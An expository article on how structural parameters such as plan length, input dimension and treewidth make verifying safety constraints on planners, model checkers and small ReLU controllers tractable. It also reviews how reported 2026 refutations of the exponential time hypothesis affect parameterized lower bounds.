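# Structural Parameters That Make Verifying AI Safety Constraints Tractable

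## What is being checked, and what makes a parameter helpful

Verification means deciding whether a system satisfies a condition on every input or run its operators allow, with a proof if it does and a counterexample if it does not. A safety constraint is a condition the system must never violate, such as staying within a budget or keeping an output below a threshold. Testing is weaker than verification because a system that passes a thousand tests may still violate the constraint on the next run.

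This coverage takes a lot of computation. For most verification problems in their general form, no known algorithm runs in reasonable time on every instance, and there are good reasons to think that none exists. Engineers still verify particular systems, including some large ones. Often one measurable feature of the instance makes this possible, such as how many steps the system takes or how tangled its map is. Parameterized complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science that Rod Downey and Michael Fellows pioneered, studies how running time depends on such features as well as on input length.

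### Three things to check

An imaginary warehouse robot will serve as the example from here on. It carries parcels between 40 zones. Every move drains the battery, and some moves risk hitting a shelf, which adds to a running total of damage. The robot must never exceed its battery budget or its damage budget. Its controller is a small neural network that takes four numbers (battery left, weight of the load, distance to the nearest obstacle, and width of the aisle) and sets the speed.

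Before the robot sets out, someone has to find a route, if one exists, that delivers every parcel and stays within both budgets. With one budget, this is close to the travelling salesman problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* states as a yes-or-no question: given a list of cities, the distances between them and a budget b, is there a tour that visits each city once, returns to the start and has total length at most b? Here, the cities are zones and the distances are battery drain. If the answer is yes, anyone given the route can check it by adding up the battery drain, but proving that the answer is no requires ruling out every possible route.

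In model checking, the program already exists and the question is whether it can violate a constraint. The checker works on a transition system, which is a set of states with arrows showing which state can follow which. A state of the robot records its zone, its battery level, its damage so far and whether it is carrying a parcel. A typical constraint is that a robot starting from the loading bay never runs out of battery away from a charger. One run that violates the constraint is enough to refute it, but to prove it the checker has to cover every state the robot can reach.

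The controller has infinitely many possible inputs, although it has no steps to follow. Verification asks whether the network maps every input in a set X, such as all readings with an obstacle less than a metre away, to an output in an acceptable set Y, such as speeds below half a metre per second. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, describe network verification in this form and note that X is typically a box or a ball and that linear constraints define Y. Sampling cannot cover all of X. But each hidden unit in a ReLU network outputs max(0, z), so the network is linear on each of finitely many regions. A checker can in principle go through these regions one at a time, but the number of them makes this difficult.

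### How hard these questions are in general

Complexity theory classifies problems, meaning infinite families of instances, by how the worst-case number of steps needed to solve an instance grows with its length. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which theorists conventionally treat as feasible. The labels below apply to methods that have to work for every robot and every warehouse, since a single robot in a single warehouse is only one instance and has no complexity class.

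NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In the travelling salesman problem, the certificate is a route within budget. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. Travelling salesman is NP-complete because it is both NP-hard and in NP. If P differs from NP, as most complexity theorists believe, travelling salesman has no polynomial-time algorithm.

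coNP is the mirror image, with short certificates for the answer no. Checking the controller has this shape, since one input in X whose output falls outside Y settles the matter. A coNP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in coNP, and it too has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Earlier work had shown network verification to be coNP-hard when X and Y are part of the input. Froese and colleagues strengthened this: the problem stays coNP-hard for networks with two layers and a single output, for every choice of X that contains an open set. So the difficulty does not come from some awkward choice of X. It is already there in the network.

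PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of NP and coNP, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. Planning and model checking are PSPACE-complete when the input describes the system by its variables instead of listing its states. For example, thirty on-off switches can be described in one line but have more than a billion joint settings. The shortest run to a failure may pass through a large share of those settings, which would make even the counterexample too long to be a useful certificate.

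### What a parameter buys

A parameter is a number that measures something about a problem instance other than its length. *Parameterized Algorithms* (Cygan, Fomin and colleagues, 2015) introduces the idea with a bouncer who expects 1,000 guests, knows which pairs would fight, and must decide whether turning away at most k = 10 people would prevent every fight. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete. Trying every subset of the guests means about 10^301 cases. Trying only the sets of ten leaves about 2.6 × 10^23, which is still too many to check.

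The bouncer can decide some guests without a search. Anyone without enemies can come in. Anyone with more than k enemies must be refused, because admitting them would mean refusing more than k others, and each such refusal lowers k by one. Once neither rule applies, each remaining guest has at most k enemies, so k refusals can settle at most k² quarrels. If more than k² quarrels remain, the answer is no. Otherwise, at most 2k² guests are still undecided, which is 200 people for k = 10, however long the original list was.

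The shrunken instance is called a kernel. Polynomial-time preprocessing produces it without changing the answer, and its size depends only on k.

A faster method starts with any pair who would fight. At least one of them must be refused, so the method tries refusing the first and, if that fails, the second, each time with one fewer refusal left. The search can branch at most ten times in a row, so it has at most 2^10 = 1,024 endings. Cygan and colleagues estimate the total at about ten million operations, which take a fraction of a second on a laptop.

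This second method is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT): its running time is at most f(k) · |x|^c, where |x| is the length of the instance, f is any computable function and the exponent c does not depend on k. Trying all sets of k guests is only XP, with running time f(k) · |x|^g(k). Both running times are polynomial for any fixed k, but the XP exponent can grow with k. For n = 1,000 and k = 5, 2^k · n is 32,000 steps and n^k is 10^15. At a billion steps per second, the first takes 32 microseconds and the second takes more than eleven days. Doubling n doubles the first time and multiplies the second by 32.

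A decidable problem has a kernel exactly when it has an FPT algorithm. Given a kernel, we can preprocess the instance in polynomial time and then solve the result by brute force in time that depends only on k. Conversely, suppose an algorithm runs in time f(k) · |x|^c. If |x| is at most f(k), the instance is already small enough to count as a kernel. If |x| is larger, the algorithm finishes within |x|^(c+1) steps, which is polynomial, so the preprocessing can solve the instance.

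Another example is checking whether a neural network layer is injective, meaning that it never sends two different inputs to the same output. For a layer with m units and d inputs, going through all the linear regions takes about m^d steps, up to a polynomial factor. Froese and colleagues found a search that branches on at most d + 1 units at a time and goes at most d levels deep, which gives about (d + 1)^d branches. With five inputs, that is 7,776 branches, regardless of the layer's width.

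### When a small parameter does not help

Graph colouring is the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into k groups so that no two adjacent vertices share a group. It is NP-hard even when k = 3. A problem that is NP-hard at a constant value of its parameter is called para-NP-hard, and an XP algorithm for it would imply P = NP. *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, by Froese and Hertrich, likewise shows that training a two-layer network is NP-hard even when the data have only two dimensions.

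The clique problem is to decide whether some k of n guests are all friends with one another. Checking every set of k guests takes about n^k steps, so the problem is in XP. It therefore cannot be NP-hard at a fixed value such as k = 100 unless P = NP, and ordinary NP-hardness does not explain why nobody has found an FPT algorithm. Theorists use a finer comparison called a parameterized reduction, which translates an instance (x, k) in time f(k) · |x|^c into an instance (x', k') with the same answer, where k' is bounded by a function of k alone.

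The condition on k' matters because an ordinary reduction can make the parameter far larger. Finding s guests with no quarrels among them is the same as refusing the other n − s, which gives an ordinary reduction between the two problems. But when s is small, the number of refusals can be huge, and the bouncer's fast method is then useless. Finding s guests who don't quarrel is as hard as finding a clique of size s, because swapping the pairs who quarrel with the pairs who don't turns one problem into the other without changing s. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as clique under parameterized reductions.

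Above W[1] sits a whole hierarchy, which Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, define through weighted circuit satisfiability: given a Boolean circuit and a number k, can one set exactly k inputs to 1 so that the output is true? The level depends on the circuit's weft, the largest number of gates with three or more inputs on any path from input to output, in circuits of constant depth. Clique needs weft 1. Give each guest an input, let small gates check for each pair of non-friends that at most one of them is in the group, and feed the results into one large AND gate. Placing k chargers so that every zone has one in it or next door needs weft 2, with a large OR gate for each zone and a large AND over them all, and this puts it in W[2]. Dropping the limits on weft and depth gives W[P]. The classes nest:

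FPT ⊆ W[1] ⊆ W[2] ⊆ … ⊆ W[P] ⊆ XP

Theorists believe that every inclusion is strict. At least one must be, since FPT and XP are known to differ.

W[1]-hardness is evidence that k has to appear in the exponent of n, but not of how fast that exponent must grow with k. Sharper bounds for clique rested on the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. The evidence from W[1]-hardness depends only on the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) recovers some of the older bounds from that assumption.

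Each of these results applies to a problem together with a parameter. The clique problem becomes easy when the parameter is Δ, the largest number of friends any guest has. If we guess one member of the clique, the others must be among that person's friends, so there are at most 2^Δ groups to try. The total time is on the order of 2^Δ · Δ² · n.

### Two parameters at once

Sometimes two parameters help only in combination, as in network verification, the example closest to the robot. Verification is already hard for networks with two layers when the number of inputs d is free. Froese and colleagues proved that finding an input with a positive output is also NP-hard for networks with a single input when the number of layers ℓ is free. If both d and ℓ are fixed, checking every region takes polynomial time. A hidden layer of n units cuts each existing region into at most about n^d pieces, so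 ℓ − 1 hidden layers produce at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions, and the checker can quickly solve the linear programs for each one. The exponent is the product of ℓ − 1 and d, so it can still grow without limit if only one of them is fixed.

The pair gives only an XP algorithm here, but other combinations do better. *Tractability via Low Dimensionality* (Ganian et al., 2026) studies the training of quantized networks, whose weights come from a small set of values. Parameterizing by depth and width does not make that problem tractable, but parameterizing by input dimension, width, and either the output dimension or the error bound gives an FPT algorithm. Formally, several parameters can be treated as one by taking their sum. In practice, each added parameter narrows the result, because all of them have to be small on the same instance.

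Parameterized complexity came late to machine learning. *Parameterized Complexity in Machine Learning* (Ganian, 2025) mainly covers Bayesian networks, missing-data completion and neural network training rather than verification.

### Which numbers are really small

Cygan and colleagues look for a parameter that there is some reason to believe is small on the instances people care about, and for an FPT algorithm that is fast when it is small. In safety problems, a parameter can be small for different reasons. Some of the robot's parameters depend on the building. For example, warehouse aisles may form a graph that is nearly a tree, even though nobody laid out the shelves to make verification easier. Other parameters are design choices. An engineer can make verification easier by sending the robot back to its charger more often, rounding its battery use to coarser units or training a controller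 with fewer layers, but these changes sacrifice some performance.

| Parameter | What it measures on the robot | What mostly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | moves between two charges, at most 60 | design |
| Cost precision | bits needed to write the battery drain or damage of one move | design, through rounding |
| Number of budgets | two, battery and damage | the task |
| Size of the state space | combinations of zone, battery level, damage so far and load | the building and the rounding |
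| Size of the specification | length of the list of rules the robot must obey | the task |
| Size of the abstraction | groups of states left after merging similar ones | design |
| Treewidth | how close the graph of 40 zones and their passages is to a tree | the building |
| Input dimension | the controller's four readings | design |
| Depth | three layers: two hidden layers of ten units each, and the output | design |
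| Undecided neurons | hidden units, out of 20, whose input can be positive or negative within X | training, and the choice of X |
| Weight precision | bits needed to write each of the controller's weights | design |

A parameter can be constant and still be too large to make verification practical. Replacing the four readings with a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels raises the input dimension to 150,528. That is still a constant, so the region-by-region method still counts as polynomial for a fixed number of layers, but nobody could run it. Froese and colleagues motivate the study of low input dimension partly by the common assumption that real data lie near a low-dimensional surface inside the input space, but their d is the number of inputs the network takes. The surface helps with a camera controller only if someone can describe X itself with a few coordinates, which is hard for real images.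 Even a small parameter may not help if f grows too fast, and the definition of FPT sets no limit on its growth. If f(k) is 2^(2^k), then k = 6 takes about 1.8 × 10^19 steps before accounting for the size of the warehouse.

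## What the hardness results assume after October 2026

A claim that a problem has no fast algorithm usually combines a proven reduction from another problem, such as clique, with a conjecture that the other problem has no fast algorithm. If the conjecture is false, the reduction is still correct but no longer rules out a fast algorithm. This happened to many of the running-time bounds in parameterized complexity in October 2026.

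### The exponential time hypothesis

The conjecture concerned 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses, each of which joins up to three variables or their negations with OR, as in "x or not y or z". The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Trying all assignments takes about 2^n steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.62^n. Later algorithms lowered the base further, but the exponent stayed proportional to n.

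In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that for some constant c > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(cn) times a polynomial. This is the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, where a clause may have up to k literals (variables or negated variables). It is the conjecture that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT in time 2^((1−ε)n), so any saving over exhaustive search disappears as clauses get longer. SETH implies ETH.

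NP-hardness gives no information about how fast a running time must grow beyond polynomial. ETH did, as the clique problem illustrates. Suppose an algorithm could find k mutual friends among N guests in time f(k) · N^o(k), meaning f(k) · N^(k/s(k)) for some s(k) that grows without limit. We could then use it to solve a 3-SAT formula by splitting the m clauses into k equal groups and listing, for each group, every setting of its variables that satisfies all its clauses. At most seven of the eight settings of three variables satisfy a clause, so each list has at most 7^(m/k) settings. With 30 clauses and k = 5, that is 7^6 = 117,649.

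Each setting becomes a vertex in a graph. An edge joins two vertices from different groups if their settings agree on every variable they share, and vertices from the same group are never joined. A clique of size k then has one vertex from each group, and together their settings satisfy the whole formula. Since N is at most k · 7^(m/k), the clique algorithm takes about 7^(m/s(k)) steps, apart from factors that depend only on k. If k grows slowly enough with m, those factors stay small while s(k) keeps growing, so the total time is 2^o(m).

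ETH gives a lower bound on the running time of 3-SAT in terms of the number of variables, n, but a formula can have far more clauses, m. By the sparsification lemma, as stated in *Lower bounds based on ETH* (Pilipczuk, 2014), ETH implies that 3-SAT also needs time exponential in n + m. So under ETH, no algorithm can find a clique of k guests among n guests in time f(k) · n^o(k), and trying every set of k guests is close to optimal.

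Reductions from clique and 3-SAT then gave such bounds for other problems, including n^Ω(d) for verifying ReLU networks with d inputs. SETH gave more exact bounds, including one for subset sum and several on how running time must depend on treewidth.

### The refutation

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that, for every fixed k, decides whether a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses is satisfiable. It also counts the satisfying assignments. Its running time is

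(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The factor log log n / √(log n) tends to zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every c > 0. This refutes ETH and therefore SETH. But the factor shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, it is 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2^100 variables.

OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It establishes a slightly weaker but still subexponential bound. Anthropic released a separate paper with an algorithm whose bound has the same form. Simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and by Shiva Kintali followed within days. Kintali's version gives a different algorithm for each ε > 0, with running time 2^(εn) times a polynomial that depends on ε. That is enough to refute ETH, which requires a single c that no algorithm can beat. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass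 posted an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

None of this makes a practical verifier faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameter choices that the algorithm tries every assignment below 2^131071 variables and clauses. An alternative version in the main text of OpenAI's paper does so below 2^(10^10) variables. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. Anthropic's algorithm has a lower threshold, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduces it further. But in a model that keeps only the main terms of the running time, no algorithm of this type gains anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

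The speed-up also does not extend to all of NP. Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity that travelling salesman and subset sum gain nothing, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. So the warehouse robot's route problem is no easier than before. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution must be a connected set of vertices. A natural encoding gives each vertex a pointer to a parent in a tree. Each pointer takes about log n bits, so the encoding needs about n log n variables. With that many variables, OpenAI's bound has an exponent of about n · √(log n) · log log n, which is worse than n.

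### Which claims lost their premise

| Claim | What it needs | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A problem is NP-, coNP-, PSPACE- or W[1]-hard | nothing, since the reduction is a theorem | stands |
| An NP-hard or coNP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | stands on an open conjecture |
| A PSPACE-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ PSPACE, which follows from P ≠ NP | stands on an open conjecture |
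| A problem that is NP-hard at a constant parameter value is not in XP | P ≠ NP | stands on an open conjecture |
| A W[1]-hard problem is not FPT | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands on an open conjecture |
| FPT and XP are different classes | nothing | stands |
| No algorithm runs in time 2^o(n), or in time f(k) · n^o(k) | ETH | premise false |
| No algorithm improves a particular base or exponent, as in 2^((1−ε)n) | SETH | premise false |

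FPT can be separated from XP without any conjecture, using the time hierarchy theorem, by which algorithms with more time can solve strictly more problems. An example is the problem of deciding whether a given program halts within n^k steps on an input of length n, with k as the parameter. Running the program answers this in roughly n^k steps, so the problem is in XP. An FPT algorithm would take time f(k) · n^c, with the same exponent c for every k, and the theorem rules this out when k is well above c.

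A bound in the last two rows may still be true, but for some problems it is now known to be false. In cluster editing, the task is to add or remove at most k friendships so that the guests fall into separate groups of mutual friends. ETH implied that no algorithm does this in time 2^o(k) · n^O(1). *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives one. The new 3-SAT algorithm did not directly provide it, so a new argument was needed to show how a running time for 3-SAT transfers to cluster editing. For clique, nobody has found an algorithm that runs in time f(k) · n^o(k), but the old argument that none exists no longer holds.

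### Why W[1] did not collapse with ETH

ETH was also the main quantitative argument that clique is not FPT. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis and the Parameterized Clique Problem*, by Chen, Eickmeyer and Flum, matches three versions of ETH with three definitions of FPT, which differ in whether one algorithm has to work for all k and whether f has to be computable. The refutation does not put clique in FPT. It would have done so only if someone had also proved the converse, that FPT ≠ W[1] implies ETH. Researchers had asked whether the converse holds, but their proofs concern a smaller class, M[1].

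M[1] is the class of problems that reduce in FPT time to a miniature version of 3-SAT. An instance of this version is a 3-SAT formula with at most k · log N variables, padded to length N, where k is the parameter. Trying every assignment takes N^k steps, so the problem is in XP.

A subexponential 3-SAT algorithm puts the miniature problem in FPT. Suppose the algorithm takes 2^(v/s(v)) steps on v variables, where s(v) grows without limit, and the formula has v = k · log N variables. If s(v) is at least k, the exponent is at most log N and the algorithm takes at most N steps. If s(v) is less than k, v is below a bound that depends only on k, so trying every assignment takes time that depends only on k. In both cases the formula's length contributes a polynomial factor, so the total is FPT time.

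The definition of FPT requires a computable f, so the cutoff must be computable too. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) explains that the version of ETH matching this requirement is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1]. The October algorithms refute this version of ETH, so M[1] = FPT.

M[1] is contained in W[1] because every miniature formula can be translated into a clique problem. We split the variables into k blocks of log N each (with k at least 3), so each block has at most N settings. For every three blocks, we create a vertex for each joint setting that satisfies all the clauses inside those blocks. We join two vertices with an edge if they come from different triples and agree on any blocks they share. The formula is satisfiable exactly when this graph has a clique of k(k−1)(k−2)/6 vertices. The clique size depends only on k, and each triple has at most N³ vertices.

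This translation runs from formulas to cliques. Collapsing W[1] would need one in the other direction, and the obvious attempt fails only when its clauses are shortened. To look for ten mutual friends among 1,000 guests, the formula encodes a guest number in binary for each of ten places. Each number takes ten bits, so there are 100 variables, which is k · log n. For every pair of guests who are not friends, the formula has clauses that forbid them from taking any two places. Each of these clauses has 20 literals, but the miniature problem allows only three. The standard way to shorten a clause adds 17 new variables. If half of all pairs are not friends, there are about 22 million clauses, and the formula grows from 100 variables to about 380 million.

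OpenAI's algorithm needs a fixed clause length, so it cannot use the version with 100 variables. No known algorithm handles clauses of any length in subexponential time with a computable cutoff, and one that did would make clique FPT and collapse W[1]. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) note in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that it is still unknown even whether any algorithm solves CNF-SAT, where clause length is unlimited, in time 2^((1−ε)n) times a polynomial in m.

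### Where FPT and W[1] stand now

As of November 2026, nobody has settled whether FPT = W[1]. That month, Virginia Vassilevska Williams and Or Zamir gave a somewhat faster algorithm for Clique, refuting the hypothesis that the previous best exponent, about ωk/3, was optimal. Here ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, which is below 2.38. Brunner and colleagues observe that when the vertices are arranged in a k × k grid and the clique must take one vertex from each row, the new algorithm improves only the constant in an exponent of order k log k.

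There is also a faster algorithm for the analogous search in hypergraphs, whose edges join h vertices instead of two. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) gives a running time of n^((1−ε)k), where ε depends on h. The exponent still grows in proportion to k, so the algorithm is far from fixed-parameter tractable.

ETH and the standard hypotheses about 3SUM (do three of n numbers add up to zero?) and all-pairs shortest paths were all refuted in the same month in autumn 2026. This is a reason for caution about every conjecture whose main support is that many people failed to refute it. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives a better reason to believe P ≠ NP: a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. The hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths had no comparable support, and each had only 15 to 20 equivalent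 problems.

FPT ≠ W[1] has some support of this kind. The lecture slides *Lower bounds for parameterized problems* list clique alongside the problem of deciding whether a nondeterministic Turing machine can halt within k steps. The two problems reduce to each other, so an FPT algorithm for clique could also be used to search k steps of any nondeterministic computation without needing about n^k time. The evidence is still weaker than for P ≠ NP, since P = NP would imply FPT = W[1] and the converse is not known.

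Theorists have begun to derive the lost bounds from other assumptions. Brunner and colleagues use the Satisfiability Hypothesis, Stearns and Hunt's 1990 conjecture that no algorithm solves CNF-SAT on formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε > 0. The October algorithms do not refute it, because their exponent, n log log n / √(log n), is larger than n^(1−ε) for large n. Under this hypothesis, many bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form. For example, vertex cover has no algorithm running in time 2^O(k^(1−ε)) · n^O(1), whereas ETH had excluded 2^o(k) · n^O(1).

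Molter assumes FPT ≠ W[1] and also names clique members in binary. If a reduction from clique produces an instance whose parameter p is at most g(k) · log n, an algorithm that solves it in 2^o(p) time would make clique FPT, again provided the cutoff is computable. This argument recovers many of the old bounds for problems that are themselves FPT, including several for treewidth.

Assuming FPT ≠ W[1] does not recover the old bound for clique, because an algorithm with running time n^√k would be consistent with that assumption. For that bound, Szeider proposes assuming directly that clique on a k × k grid has no 2^o(k log k)-time algorithm. This implies that ordinary clique has no f(k) · n^o(k)-time algorithm. Bounds derived from clique can rest on this assumption instead of ETH if the reduction's new parameter is at most proportional to k.

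## Horizon: how many steps must be checked

The horizon is the number of steps that a plan or a run may take. The warehouse robot makes at most 60 moves between two charges. Checking runs of up to 60 moves may be far easier than checking runs of any length, depending on the number of choices at each step and on whether the system's states are listed individually or only described compactly. Planning is the best place to start, because researchers have classified its variants by plan length in unusual detail.

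### Why plans can be exponentially long

STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and two lists: the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) writes these lists as add(a) and del(a) for an action a. A state s is the set of true facts, and a turns it into (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one where the goal facts hold.

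SAS+ is a similar language whose variables can take more than two values, so a single variable can record which of 40 zones the robot is in. An instance consists of variables, actions, an initial state that gives every variable a value, and a goal that gives values to some of them. Each action a has a precondition pre(a) and an effect eff(a), which also give values to some of the variables. The action is valid in a state that agrees with pre(a), and it changes only the variables in eff(a). For example, "move from zone 3 to zone 4" has the precondition position = 3 and the effect position = 4. Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues point out in *A Complete Parameterized Complexity Analysis of Bounded Planning* (2013) that translations between the two languages preserve plan length, so general results about length hold for both.

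A planning problem with a short description can require a very long plan. For example, a problem might have n bits that all start at 0 and must all become 1. Each bit has one action, which sets that bit to 1 and all lower bits to 0, and which is allowed only when that bit is 0 and all lower bits are 1. The only plan counts through every n-bit binary number, which takes 2^n − 1 actions. With 30 bits, that is more than a billion. Similarly, the shortest solution to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with d disks takes 2^d − 1 moves, as *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) notes.

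A plan this long cannot serve as a short certificate. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. To show that polynomial memory is enough, he used a procedure that halves the plan. To decide whether at most N actions lead from state S1 to state S2, the procedure tries every state S3 as the midpoint and checks each half the same way, reusing the first half's memory for the second. With n facts, N is at most 2^n, so the halving goes about n levels deep, and each level stores only a few states. For 30 facts, this takes a few thousand bits. The running time is impractical, though, because the procedure may have to try up to 2^30 midpoints at every level.

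To prove hardness, Bylander turned each transition of a Turing machine, at each square of its tape, into an action. The proof needs only two preconditions and two effects per action. If actions can only make facts true, however, a plan never needs more actions than there are facts, so the problem drops to NP.

Nobody knows exactly how simple actions must be to rule out exponentially long plans. Deciding whether a plan exists is still PSPACE-complete when each action has two preconditions and one effect, and its complexity is open when each has one of both. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1*, used a SAT solver to find the hardest cases of the second kind. With five variables, the shortest plan for the hardest case has 29 actions, slightly fewer than the 31 a counter would need. With six variables, it has 39, well below the 63 for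 a counter.

### Plan length as the parameter

Now suppose we only want to know whether a plan of at most k actions exists. With 100 actions to choose from, there are about 100^k sequences, and checking one sequence is easy. The problem is therefore in XP. At a billion sequences per second, k = 5 takes ten seconds and k = 10 takes more than 3,000 years.

No FPT algorithm is likely in general, because the W[2]-complete problem of placing k chargers to cover every zone can be written as a planning problem. Each zone has one action, "install a charger here", which has no preconditions and marks that zone and its neighbours as covered. The goal is to cover every zone, so a plan of k actions is a placement of k chargers. Bäckström and colleagues gave this argument for hitting set, a more general version of the charger problem.

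Bounded planning is also no harder than W[2], because we can state it as a short logical formula: there are k actions such that, for every variable and every value, all the preconditions and the goal are met. Downey, Fellows and Stege showed in 1999 that the problem is W[1]-hard and conjectured that it is W[1]-complete. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (Bäckström, Chen and colleagues, 2012) showed that it is W[2]-complete, so the conjecture is false unless W[1] = W[2].

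The problem is in W[2] because a condition must be checked for every variable, and limiting the number of effects per action removes that requirement. If each action changes one variable, k actions change at most k variables, and any precondition that does not already hold in the initial state must concern one of them. It is therefore enough to guess the k actions and the k variables and check them against each other, which puts the problem in W[1]. A similar argument works for any fixed number of effects. The full classification by plan length follows.

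| Preconditions per action | One effect | Two effects | A fixed number, three or more | No limit on effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | polynomial | FPT | W[1]-complete | W[2]-complete |
| One or more | W[1]-complete | W[1]-complete | W[1]-complete | W[2]-complete |

Classical complexity theory doesn't capture some of these differences. Planning is PSPACE-complete whether each action is limited to one effect or can have any number, but only the unrestricted version is W[2]-hard. Engineers have found single-effect actions sufficient for much of the planning on board spacecraft.

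### From two effects to three

The top row of the table shows a sharp change between two effects and three. Without preconditions, an action is always available, so the only difficulty is that it may repair one variable and spoil another.

With two effects, each such action repairs one variable, u, and spoils at most one other, v. We draw it as an arrow from v to u. A later action must then repair v, perhaps spoiling a third variable, and the chain must end with an action that spoils nothing, which we draw as an arrow from a special root. After a preliminary step to handle actions that repair two variables at once, a plan of k actions is a tree of k arrows that connects the root to every variable that starts with the wrong value. Finding such a tree is the directed Steiner tree problem, which has an FPT algorithm.

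When actions can have three effects, the problem can encode clique. Suppose the guests come in k groups and we want one guest from each group so that all k are friends with each other. Each guest has a variable that starts at 0 and must end at 0, and each pair of groups has a variable that starts at 0 and must end at 1. For every two friends from different groups, one action sets the variable for their pair of groups to 1, but also sets both friends' own variables to 1. For every guest, another action resets that guest's variable to 0.

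A plan needs at least one friendship action for each of the k(k−1)/2 pairs of groups. If we allow only k more actions, the plan can reset only k guests. The friendships must therefore involve just one guest from each group, and those guests form a clique. For four groups, the limit is ten actions, six for friendships and four for resets. This limit is the new parameter, and it depends only on k, so the reduction proves W[1]-hardness.

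*Parameterized Complexity and Kernel Bounds for Hard Planning Problems* (Bäckström, Jonsson and colleagues, 2012) cited ETH as evidence that W[1]-complete problems are not FPT, so this conclusion now depends only on the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. For planning with unlimited effects, Szeider's hypothesis about clique on a grid also rules out algorithms that run in time f(k) · n^o(k), because a different reduction leaves k unchanged. This reduction creates one action for each guest, which marks the guest's group as represented. For every two strangers from different groups, it adds a fact that the actions of all other members of those two groups make true. A plan of k actions must choose one guest from each group, and it leaves a fact false exactly when it chooses two strangers.

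### When each value has one source

Planning is also FPT when no two actions set the same variable to the same value. The algorithm of Bäckström and colleagues starts with an empty plan and looks for a value that an action or the goal requires but that is missing at that point in the plan. Only one action can supply it, and there are at most k places to insert that action. The algorithm tries each place and repeats the process at most k times, so its search tree has about k^k nodes. This is 3,125 nodes for k = 5 and ten billion for k = 10, regardless of how many actions the instance has.

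A start-up procedure with one command for each switch setting might satisfy this condition. The robot does not, since it can enter a zone from several neighbouring ones. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* shows that the problem is still FPT under a weaker condition, where every action has at most c preconditions and at most d actions set any given value, for constant c and d. Many delivery problems from planning competitions meet this weaker condition, which may help explain why planners solve them. A battery variable can violate it, because moves all over the building can leave the battery at the same level. But if only four moves are possible from any zone, trying them all gives at most 4^k routes, which is about a million for k = 10 and about 10^36 for k = 60.

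Like every FPT problem, planning with one source per value has a kernel, but the general argument gives one of size around k^k, far larger than the kernel for vertex cover. Bäckström and colleagues proved that neither this problem nor planning with two effects and no preconditions has a polynomial-size kernel unless coNP is contained in NP/poly. That containment would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, and few theorists expect such a collapse. The refutation of ETH does not affect this assumption.

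The proof for the one-source case combines t planning instances into one that has a plan exactly when at least one of the originals does, and it adds only about 6 log t actions to the permitted length. If polynomial kernels existed, preprocessing could shrink the combination of a huge batch of instances to fewer bits than there are instances in the batch. In practice, a tool may still simplify many instances a great deal. But no polynomial-time preprocessing can guarantee to reduce every instance to, say, k^5 actions and variables, so the problem left to search may still be large.

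### Unrolling a system step by step

A counterexample to a safety constraint is itself a plan, with a violation as its goal. Bounded model checking looks for one of at most k steps by writing the question as a SAT formula. Let I describe the initial states, T the possible transitions and P the constraint. A violation at step k exists exactly when this formula is satisfiable:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬P(sₖ)

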